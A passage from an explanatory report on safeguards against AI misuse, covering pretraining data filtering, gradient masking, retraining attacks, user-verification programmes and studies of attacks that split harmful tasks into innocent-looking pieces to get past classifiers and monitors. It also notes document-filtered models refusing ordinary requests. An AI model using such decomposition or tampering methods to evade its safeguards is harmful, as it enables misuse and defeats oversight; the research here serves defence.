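On the last test, where a model can't compare the options, the filtered models score at or near chance. Their higher scores in the first column are due in large part to guessable questions. The filtered models still got about half right on the items that other models could answer without seeing the question.

A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed multiple-choice exams, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format rather than ignorant of the biology. To check this, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on almost 99,000 exam-style documents with the biology filtered out. Both gained about two points on the harder-to-guess questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, which is good evidence that the filter removed knowledge.

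Filtering did little or no harm to general ability. On average across four tests of general knowledge, reasoning and comprehension, the unfiltered model scored 56.1%, the strongly filtered one 55.5% and the weakly filtered one 57.9%.

The main weakness of these results is that the unfiltered model didn't know much either, so the filter had little learning to prevent. The researchers stopped improving the model once it passed 50% on the original questions, because of the cost, and on the strictest test it scored only eleven points above chance. A stronger model could learn more from the documents that slipped through the filter.

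### What happens when someone teaches it back

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can try to train the missing knowledge back in, and O'Brien and colleagues tested this. They trained the models on the WMDP biology papers, including those used to write the benchmark's questions, so the attack used about the most relevant material available. Each of the four versions of the attack ran for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, taking some 17 hours on two high-end chips. Other researchers had generally undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted better than the circuit-broken ones in every tampering test except one, in which the researchers altered the models' activations on multiple-choice questions. Filtering outperformed safeguards added after training by more than tenfold.

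A second experiment repeated the training with Wikipedia text in place of the biology papers. Łucki and colleagues had used the same test against unlearning on a smaller scale. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the training hadn't taught the model any biology. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore disable the safeguard by accident, and an attacker could disable it without finding any hazardous papers.

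It is debatable how much protection 10,000 steps gives. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this isn't much training in absolute terms, and that a person who can manage a hundred steps can almost certainly manage several thousand. They expect data to be the bottleneck, because assembling good training material on a hazardous subject takes expert work and could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and truly dangerous material may be much harder to get than the proxy papers in their test. But they also say that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a collection relates to its effect. An attacker who already has the papers and can understand them needs the model less, so the safeguard works best against people who know little, who are also the people a model can help most.

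The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training text, hoping to confuse the model further. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the biological text made them better at guessing. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other groups removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exact scientific facts come from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, while rudeness or a willingness to help with crime doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

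Even a successful filter limits only what the model learns, so the model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. Combining the filter with circuit breaking helped with this problem.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, which is a crude way to filter. A news story about hydroponic farming may mention food poisoning in one sentence, and a textbook chapter may contain a single sensitive paragraph. Models can also learn a surprising amount from small fragments. GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English web pages in 2019, picked up some French from phrases scattered through them. A filter that works on whole documents must either let sensitive fragments through or discard a lot of good text to catch them.

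Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They could not train models large enough to show dangerous skills, so as a stand-in they tried to keep the models from learning medicine while preserving neighbouring subjects such as biology. To label the tokens, they used a tool that breaks an existing language model's activations into thousands of interpretable features. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated several medical features, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They used these labels to train a classifier small enough to run over the whole training set.

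They tried two ways of using the labels. In *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens as part of the text but never learns to predict them. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. This makes some sentences incoherent, but it prevents the model from learning medicine by reading those tokens as context.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect in computation. A model's *loss* on a text says how badly it predicts the next token, and it falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation on training. The researchers trained a series of unfiltered models, drew the curve of medical loss against computation, and then looked up where each filtered model would sit on it. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered one with a hundredth of the training, the slowdown is a factor of 100:

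slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

The study covered models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, while filtering whole documents gave about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extrapolating the baseline curve, because the models span only about two orders of magnitude of computation. Its exact value is therefore less reliable than the large gap between the two methods.

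The tests in plain language gave similar results. The largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. A judging model rated the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The researchers saw no noticeable loss on general science and the humanities, and a slight loss on biology. When they varied the share of tokens discarded from 3% to 50%, filtering tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

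Filtered models still improve in medical loss as they get larger, but much more slowly than unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford warn that the growing slowdown might even reverse at larger scales, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through the filter. Their largest model is small by current standards, so it remains seriously uncertain whether the result applies to frontier models.

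They also compared filtering with RMU by retraining each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. The RMU model started with a much higher medical loss than the filtered models, but its loss dropped almost as soon as retraining began. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal took 13 times as much text to undo as RMU, loss masking took three times as much, and document filtering took only one and a half times as much. The advantage of filtering over RMU grew with model size. Poor performance before retraining is therefore weak evidence that the removed knowledge is hard to restore.

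When the researchers flipped a share of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to discard far more text. This kept medical knowledge out but made the models somewhat worse at everything, and larger models were needed to recover the general skills from the remaining text.

Removing medical tokens from the training data didn't make it harder to train models to refuse health questions, as it might have if the models couldn't recognise such questions. After refusal training, the token-filtered models refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. But models trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learn to tell familiar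 words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging harm. A developer can thus combine filtering with refusal training, at least if the filter works on tokens.

### Storing the knowledge where a developer can delete it

Filtering requires correct labels before training starts, and the model learns as much from a hazardous document that escapes the filter as from any other document. Localization is meant to reduce the harm from labelling mistakes by keeping the hazardous text in training and then deleting the parameters that store the hazardous knowledge.

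During training, each piece of text produces a *gradient*, a list showing how to change every parameter so that the model predicts that text better. In 2024 Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed *gradient routing*, which blocks parts of this signal depending on the text, so that chosen subjects update only chosen parts of the network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined it into *selective gradient masking*. They reserve a few components in every layer for the hazardous subject. In their main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, and 64 of 4,096 units in the part that processes each token separately. They then sort the training text into three groups:

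| Label on the text | While the model predicts the text | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All parameters take part | Only the reserved ones |
| Harmless | The reserved parameters count as zero | Only the general ones |
| None, because the classifier is unsure | All parameters take part | All |

The rule for harmless text forces the general parameters to work without the reserved ones, so deleting the reserved ones later does little damage. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. The version by Cloud and colleagues blocked the training signal at the activations instead of at the parameters. This also disrupted learning in other parameters, because the signal has to pass through the activations to reach them, and it still let some hazardous text update parameters outside the reserved set.

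The method's main attraction is how it handles unlabelled hazardous text. Nothing forces this text into the reserved parameters, but once the labelled examples have put the subject there, those parameters help to predict unlabelled text on the same subject, so that text mostly changes them too. Cloud and colleagues had guessed this would happen and called it *absorption*. Shilov and colleagues tested it by measuring how strongly different texts pushed each group of parameters to change. With no masking applied, hazardous text had a much stronger effect on the reserved parameters. The general parameters responded more to harmless text, but this difference was smaller and doesn't fully explain how well the method tolerates errors. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

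To measure the leak, they trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and deliberately left some of it unlabelled. They then estimated how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to train on to match what their model still knew after the deletion. In one run, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens added about as much knowledge to the general parameters as 965,000 tokens would have added to an ordinary model, a leak of less than 1%. The leak with a filter is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on every token the filter misses. For the largest model, with 64 million parameters, the leak stayed at 2% or below even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Larger models leaked less.

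Shilov and colleagues then tested a more realistic case. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using the topic labels that Wikipedia's own classifier assigns to articles. They compared their method with a weak filter, which left out the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Articles on other topics can still contain some biology, so the labels contain natural errors.

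At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model. On neighbouring subjects, it fell between the two filtered models, because it learned some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter had removed. The masked model needed roughly 5% more training to match an ordinary model on general subjects. The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on those subjects because they trained on other articles in place of the removed ones.

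In the retraining test, the RMU model regained its original grasp of biology after 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology text. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the strictly filtered and masked models each took 350. Masking was therefore about as hard to reverse as filtering, and took seven times as many steps to reverse as RMU. Document filtering's advantage over RMU was far larger here than the 1.5 times that Rathi and Radford found, and O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold advantage over a different set of safeguards. The studies used different models, subjects and definitions of recovery. In all of them, leaving knowledge out, or deleting the parameters that hold it, lasted longer than suppressing it afterwards, but they don't give developers a reliable estimate of how much longer.

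Localization has the least supporting evidence of the methods that act during training. The models tested are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and biology made up almost 4% of the training text, which Shilov and colleagues think is more than a truly hazardous subject would. They measured only loss, because models this small can't give meaningful results on WMDP. They did check that the loss rose across biology text generally and not just on a few words. But a model that predicts encyclopedia articles badly may still have the skill an attacker wants, and testing that would require a model large enough to have the skill in the first place.

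## The case for withholding capability from unverified users

Capability removal takes a hazardous skill away from everybody, and a classifier has to judge each request from its text. Managed access avoids both problems by verifying users first and giving the full model only to those who pass.

Verifying users adds evidence that the text of a request can't provide. An attacker and a professional tester may send identical requests for an exploit, but normally only the tester can show an accreditation and a record of past work. Someone outside the conversation can also check an attacker's cover story. Splitting a harmful task into smaller requests becomes harder too if at least one of them falls in the restricted area, because each account needs approval for access. The mundane requests stay open to everyone, since providers won't ask for identification before answering ordinary programming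 questions.

### Four ways to hold a capability back

The simplest design is to release one model with two levels of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. The levels can differ by subject. When Anthropic launched the pair in June 2026, it lifted the cyber safeguards for members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. It planned a separate programme for biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

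This design needs no extra training, but someone who steals or jailbreaks the model could still use the capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the unsafeguarded biology capabilities, for instance by stealing the model's parameters. Anthropic did not believe such states were prioritising this.

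Localization would let a developer get two models from one training run. After training hazardous knowledge into reserved parameters, the developer would save a complete copy for approved users and delete those parameters from the public copy. Data filtering would require two training runs to produce both models. Jailbreaking the public copy would reveal little hazardous knowledge, and the developer could keep the complete copy on fewer machines, although a thief could still target it. But Shilov and colleagues have tested localization only on small models, so it is unproven on larger ones.

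*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) proposes another route. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so the developer could keep sensitive documents in a restricted database that the model consults only for trusted users, and could add or withdraw documents without retraining. This probably suits factual knowledge better than skills such as exploit development, which a model won't gain from reading a few documents. A leak would also be serious, because anyone could paste the leaked text into the public model.

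The fourth design is fallback to a weaker model. Fable 5 uses it, as does Opus 5, a cheaper model that Anthropic released in July 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, but requests for penetration testing, exploit generation or vulnerability scanning of compiled software go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. It could relax them partly because it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, and the model was far behind Mythos 5 at developing exploits.

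Falling back to an older model makes false alarms less disruptive. A student whose question triggers the classifier still gets a competent answer, along with a notice of the switch. Anthropic's apps work this way, but programmers who call Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason unless they have opted in to fallback.

This design assumes that the weaker fallback model is safe enough to offer, but the fallback model keeps improving. Fable 5 initially sent biology requests to Opus 4.8, whereas Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists Opus 5 as the model that completed them in its tests. Fallback also lets an attacker who splits a task into pieces use a strong model for the innocent-looking pieces and a weaker one for the flagged piece. Jones and colleagues found that such combinations can be dangerous, although their weak models were much more likely to produce malicious output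 than Opus 4.8 should be.

### Verification for security work

Anthropic began its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026, alongside Opus 4.7 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*). The program originally had one level of access, but since October it has had three, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, with a Blue and a Red tier.

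| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What the company checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that reported flaws are real | Identity, a description of the work, account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | The same, plus evidence of professional offensive work and stricter security |
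| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adult individuals | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised assessments, specialised cyber models | Identity, intended use and risk |

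An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can prove itself with a recognised accreditation, a recent credit for a published vulnerability, or full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams. A company's in-house team must name its leader, document the company's security programme and provide some evidence of its skills, such as certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic wants sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

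These checks establish fairly well who is doing the work, but are less useful for showing whether a particular test is authorised. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the model still can't tell whether the current target is on the approved list.

Other rules are meant to stop unapproved people from using an approved user's access. Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to have phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks. Its Defense Access rules become stricter on 15 December. Approved organisations need separate permission to use the model for customers. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak users pass their access on to outsiders.

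Approval loosens the classifiers but does not switch them off. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data, several other activities and any request that states a malicious purpose. By default it also retains participants' data and has people review automated warnings, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid retention. Verified users are therefore still subject to intent recognition, but the threshold is higher and the person behind the account is known.

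OpenAI also grades access by the strength of the model. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red access. Red organisations can use the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber model but need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Someone who gets into Blue under false pretences therefore doesn't gain access to OpenAI's strongest cyber abilities.

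### Verification for biology

Life-science programmes vet institutions more than individuals. In August 2026, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it enrolled the first participants in a programme developed with the US government. Vetted life scientists can now apply for the latest Mythos model through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Joining the program relaxes only the biology safeguards.

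*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, one of OpenAI's two access routes, lets organisations use its mainstream models for approved work such as vaccine development and public health. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. They also declare whether they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders who might abuse access, and a named person in charge of those controls. If they suspect misuse, they must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. These terms address the risk that a respectable laboratory employs a dangerous person, whom a check on the laboratory alone would miss.

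The other route is access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models that OpenAI built for life-science research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gives three conditions for access: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, proper oversight against misuse, and a secure environment restricted to approved users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. *Discovery* covers everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and uses an older model with stricter monitoring. *Research* covers frontier work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, for a limited set of organisations. A laboratory with Discovery access needs a further review to use Research.

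### False credentials

An attacker may lie on the application or use the identity of someone who would pass. An applicant who gives their real identity may still have bad intentions. The lowest tiers are the most vulnerable because they admit individuals with little track record. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and an unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven.

Verification systems can also fail without being attacked. In November 2026, OpenAI told some individual Daybreak Blue users that it had found a technical fault in its verification process and removed their access, and asked them to reapply. It didn't suggest that anyone had exploited the fault, but any safety argument that relies on verification has to allow for such faults.

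Supporters can reply that even imperfect checks make misuse harder. Typing a false job description takes seconds, but setting up a convincing fake testing firm takes a business registration, outside evidence and staff who pass background checks. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to register a physical security key, which makes stolen passwords less useful. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants also go through a government ID check. If someone then misuses the model, the company has a name and often a log of the requests. This should deter an ordinary criminal more than a state agency that can create a real company with real employees.

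The reply is stronger for the higher tiers, where the evidence is harder to fake. At the lowest tier, much of the protection comes from limiting what approved users can do. For example, Anthropic leaves exploit development out of Defense Access.

### Excluded researchers

Any system of credentials favours people who already have them. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or for Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two or more certified testers and provide recent evidence of its work.

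Access also depends on location. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind to US companies. It opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September, but its plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities. Daybreak isn't available in every region.

Some of these exclusions are deliberate. In October, the page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons the company might reject an organisation, including the risk that someone could divert the capability or that a government could compel access to it. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By December the list was no longer on the page, which makes it harder for rejected applicants to work out why they were turned down.

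Companies can widen access as their checks improve, and to some extent they have. An organisation that applies for a high tier at Anthropic but qualifies for a lower one can use the lower tier while its review continues, and an applicant that fails altogether can still use the public models. Human genome data provides a working precedent for researchers. RAND, a US research organisation, cites it as a case where controlled access protects privacy without preventing legitimate research. In an October 2026 interview, Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, described the aim as "managed access and not blanket prohibitions".

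These replies help the small firm more than the foreign laboratory. A firm can get certifications and wait a year, but a laboratory can't change the laws of its country. Managed access still excludes fewer people than removing the skill for everyone, but it lets a company choose who is excluded, sometimes together with the US government.

### Models outside the scheme

A verification programme covers only the models of the company that runs it. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models for biological risk and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. An attacker who fails Anthropic's checks can therefore try a downloaded model, which requires no verification. How much this weakens the case depends on the gap between the best restricted model and the best open one for the task in question.

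Guerra did not conclude that managed access is pointless. She pointed out that information is one small step towards a biological attack, and that an attacker must also obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. RAND's strategy puts obstacles along the whole route:

- managing access to information, through stronger model safeguards and managed-access programmes
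- keeping dangerous materials from attackers, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA
- detecting misuse early through real-time monitoring
- responding quickly and identifying who was responsible, which may deter an attack in the first place

Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on which model the buyer used, so it can catch someone who relied on an open-weight model or who got past a model's safeguards by splitting up the task. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but wouldn't by themselves slow a state with a weapons programme. Against a state, she puts more hope in early detection and attribution.

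RAND designed this strategy for pandemic-scale biological attacks, and it applies less well to cyberattacks. Someone breaking into a network doesn't need to order DNA, so defenders can't stop the attack by controlling materials and have to rely more on controlling access, detecting intrusions and responding to them.

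## Whether a disguised request can be told from an honest one

Verification programmes are based on the idea that a request for an exploit looks the same whoever sends it. If this is true of disguised requests in general, better classifiers won't help, and a service has to rely on what it knows about its users or on limits on what its model can do. But if disguised requests usually carry some trace of their purpose, developers can train classifiers to detect it and leave the capability available to everyone else. Supporters of intent recognition and supporters of removal disagree first about which of these is true.

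Sun and colleagues, who described the two worlds with identical records, also worked out the consequences of the ambiguity. They imagined a defender whose only disadvantage is not knowing who combines the answers outside the service. It has the full history of requests and unlimited computing power, and it knows exactly which accounts the service can link and which piece of which harmful task each request would supply.

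When an honest user and a malicious one send the same requests, further analysis of those requests can't reveal where the answer goes. A draft answer, a classifier's score and the model's activations don't help, because they all derive from the requests.

### The price of blocking piece A

Suppose ten honest users and one attacker ask for piece A, and nothing in the records distinguishes the attacker. A rule that blocks the attacker's request half the time also blocks each honest request half the time, so it refuses five honest users on average. But the attacker needs every piece, so the defender only has to withhold one, and should choose the piece that the fewest honest users want. If only three honest users ask for piece C, withholding it stops the attack for certain and refuses three honest users instead of ten.

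Adding up these costs over all the tasks that the service wants to protect gives the lowest attack success that any rule can achieve:

minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

- *Attack success* is the probability that the attacker obtains every piece of the least protected task, with one request for each piece.
- *D* measures how much honest demand stands in the way. For each task, take the piece with the fewest matched benign requests and count those requests. D is the sum of these counts over all tasks.
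- *B* is the number of matched benign requests that the defender blocks on average. It has nothing to do with piece B.
- The *max* keeps the result from falling below zero once the defender blocks D or more honest requests.

A simple rule reaches this minimum. The defender secretly tosses a weighted coin that lands heads with probability B/D. If it lands heads, the defender refuses everyone the least-wanted piece of each task. Otherwise, the defender refuses nothing. The proof assumes that the tasks don't share pieces and that attackers can't get the pieces any other way.

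Sun and colleagues worked through a balanced case with 91 harmful tasks, 365 pieces and one matched benign request for each piece. To stop every attack, the defender must block one piece of each task, which also denies 91 benign requests. D is therefore 91, or 24.93% of the 365 benign requests. The share is close to a quarter because the tasks have about four pieces each. If the operator lets the defender deny only 1% of the benign requests, B is 3.65, and attack success can't fall below 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%. With a 10% limit, it can't fall below about 60%.

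The researchers also used the 11,393 honest requests they had generated for the same pieces, between 10 and 53 for each. Full protection then required blocking 17.54% of these requests, because the defender could target pieces with unusually few honest requesters. By the same formula, attacks would still succeed about 94% of the time if the defender could block at most 1% of honest requests. When they let tasks share pieces, so that one block could disrupt several attacks, full protection required blocking as little as 13.4%.

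These percentages count only the honest users who want the same pieces as the attacker, and an operator may care more about its customers as a whole. In two of the study's simulations, matched requests made up about 5% and 0.06% of honest traffic, so refusing a quarter of them would affect about one honest request in 80 and fewer than one in 6,000, respectively. Some operators would accept that. Anthropic already refuses exploit development to everyone outside its verification programme, a far higher denial rate for that piece than the formula requires.

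The formula therefore gives the usefulness a service loses by blocking, which depends on how ordinary the blocked pieces are. A service loses nothing by withholding a piece that no honest user wants, whereas debugging and general programming are a large part of what customers pay for. The calculation also requires the defender to have a complete list of harmful tasks and their pieces, which no real service has.

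### When account history helps

The formula no longer holds if the service can tell the attacker from honest users by its records, and account history may make this possible. Suppose that the honest people who ask for A are returning customers, while the attacker opens a new account for each piece so that the service can't link the pieces. The service can then refuse A to new accounts and keep answering returning customers.

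In one test, Sun and colleagues had the honest requests for each piece come from a single stable group that the service could recognise. Refusing newcomers then stopped every attack and denied only about 0.80% of matched benign requests. When every honest user also arrived under a new identity, stopping every attack again meant denying 17.54% of those requests.

Real traffic presumably falls between these extremes. Across randomly generated patterns, a 1% limit on denials left a median attack success of 80%, and for nine patterns in ten, attack success was between 36% and 91%. Nobody outside the companies can say where a real service would fall in that range, because public collections of conversations don't show which accounts belong to one person or who pools answers. The burden also falls particularly on honest newcomers, who may include the student asking about A for the first time.

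Linking accounts is more powerful. If a monitor had exact information about whose answers were combined, it could refuse only the last piece each attacker needed. In the study, such a monitor stopped every attack without refusing any honest requests. Verified identities, payment records and reputation bring a service closer to having this information, but each makes the service less private or harder to join. Without reliable links between accounts, repeated attempts remove the advantage of account history.

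### Ten policies on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues then compared monitors that a service could build with the ideal one. They generated 500 synthetic cyber programming tasks, each with an unauthorised purpose, and ran them only in a closed test environment. They used nine to develop the procedure. Two commercial models refused all of the other 491 when asked outright. The attacker's local model, an open-weight Qwen model with its refusals removed, then split each task into pieces, with one request per piece, and the researchers sent each request to the protected service once.

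In 262 cases, every answer worked and the pieces fitted together. In the other 229, the attack failed even without a monitor. The formula ignores these failures because it counts an attack as successful once the attacker has all the answers. A real attacker who splits up a difficult task will sometimes fail this way, though more attempts or a better local model would presumably reduce these failures.

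The researchers used language models to rewrite the attacker's requests in honest settings, and kept a rewritten request only if the service's answer to it passed the same tests. For the main experiment, they kept the 91 tasks that had at least ten of these matched benign requests for every piece. They also added 1.5 million ordinary requests, such as questions people had asked chatbots and search engines. A policy counted as usable if it denied at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary ones.

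They tuned the policies on some groups of tasks and scored them on others, which left 21 tasks for the final comparison. Each attacker had one attempt per piece.

| Policy | What it uses | Attack success | Matched benign requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns | Wording of the current request | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian | A harm classifier on the current request | 100% | 0% |
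| TwinGate | Decisions on similar earlier requests | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering | Groups of similar requests, which a judging model reviews | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary | A judging model with a summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Task descriptions | A judging model with related requests and descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
| Neutral records | A judging model with a plain record of what each request provides | 100% | 0% |
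| Known pieces | The closest match among 365 known pieces, counted by task | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact list | The researchers' own list of which request provides which piece | 0% | 22.3% |

All ten policies stayed within the limit for ordinary requests. The running summary was the only one that stopped any attacks within both limits, and it lowered attack success by only 2.4 points. Four others blocked no relevant requests, because no setting that stopped attacks also met both limits. For example, the TwinGate settings that met the 1% limit blocked between 43% and 63% of ordinary traffic.

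The researchers then tried 11 groups of tasks that had not been used to tune the policies. Policies within both limits left attack success at 99% or higher. The running summary lowered attack success to 2.5%, but only by denying 65% of the matched benign requests.

Poor understanding of the requests doesn't explain these results, because five of the eight scoring methods distinguished requests for the protected pieces from ordinary traffic with an *AUC* of 0.97 to 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen target above a randomly chosen non-target, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But every usable policy that blocked anything refused attackers and the honest users matched to them at rates too close to tell apart. Even the policy with the exact list, which made no recognition errors, had to deny more than a fifth of the matched requests.

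The rewritten honest requests all began with the same 162 characters, which the attacker's requests lacked. This made some methods initially seem able to spot the attackers, and the word-pattern classifier separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly. When the researchers deleted the passage, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.49, about chance. Without this check, they could easily have reported a successful defence.

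A more basic limitation is that the experiment can't show whether real attackers write like honest users. The researchers decided at random which of several equivalent requests belonged to the attacker, so honest and hostile requests were alike by design. This makes it a fair test of monitors under the theorem's conditions. The tasks were also synthetic and all came from cybersecurity. Sun and colleagues describe their results as evidence about a mechanism and don't estimate how common such attacks are.

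### Traces in the pieces

Evidence from realistic pieces is less one-sided. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. A *stateful* defence takes account of earlier requests as well as the current one. The test is meant to use questions that a safe model refuses and a weak model can't answer.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into 4,800 more dangerous candidates. They kept a question only if several strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused it, and weak open-weight models usually got it wrong. Fifty biology questions and some cybersecurity questions passed. The researchers then put the biology questions to each strong model in three ways: directly, through jailbreaks, and as smaller questions written by a weak model, which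 later combined the answers. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting helped most against GPT-5, the model that refused most reliably and best resisted jailbreaks. Making models harder to jailbreak may therefore leave splitting as the better option for attackers. But GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces, so about half of them evidently still looked suspicious. Splitting also scored worse than asking directly on ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model answered readily.

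The researchers also compared activations in Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, by reducing the activations for each prompt to a point on a two-dimensional map. Jailbreak prompts fell near the refused questions, while the pieces mostly fell near the ordinary WMDP questions that models answer. The more pieces a question was split into, the more harmless they looked on the map. This fits the prediction that piece A doesn't activate the harm representation. But such maps distort distances, and this one covers only one small model. Brown and colleagues also didn't measure how far each piece lay along a harmfulness direction, the method used in the earlier work on harm representations.

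To measure more exactly how well disguised requests can be told from honest ones, the researchers tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, on two sets of prompts, one derived from the refused questions and the other from ordinary WMDP questions. Its AUC was 0.71 for jailbreaks and 0.60 for pieces. Further training on a fifth of the prompts raised its AUC to 0.89 for jailbreaks but only 0.76 for pieces.

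An AUC of 0.76 is well above chance, so these pieces contained some evidence of their origin. Supporters of classifiers can reasonably expect better detectors to find more. But the harmless pieces in this test came from different questions, so a detector could score well by learning how the two sets of questions differ in subject and wording. Detection would probably be harder if the benign requests were matched to the disguised ones.

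Judging each user's prompts together improved detection. For every account, the researchers took the 30 prompts that a classifier had rated most suspicious and gave them to a second model, which judged the user. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Attackers who hid their requests among many harmless ones could still cause more false alarms. The method also assumes that the service can trace all the requests to one user, an assumption that Sun and colleagues drop.

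### Agents that do the work

An AI *agent* is a model that can act through software tools, for example by editing files or querying a database. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven agents on DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful office tasks such as falsifying audit records, tampering with invoices and stealing data. They used 101 hand-written templates to design tasks that could be divided into steps. Another language model, GPT-4o, then split each task into three to nine instructions.

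Three safety classifiers that were not used to build the benchmark labelled about 97% of the instructions harmless when given them one at a time. The researchers checked 150 of these labels by hand and agreed with at least 94% of each classifier's.

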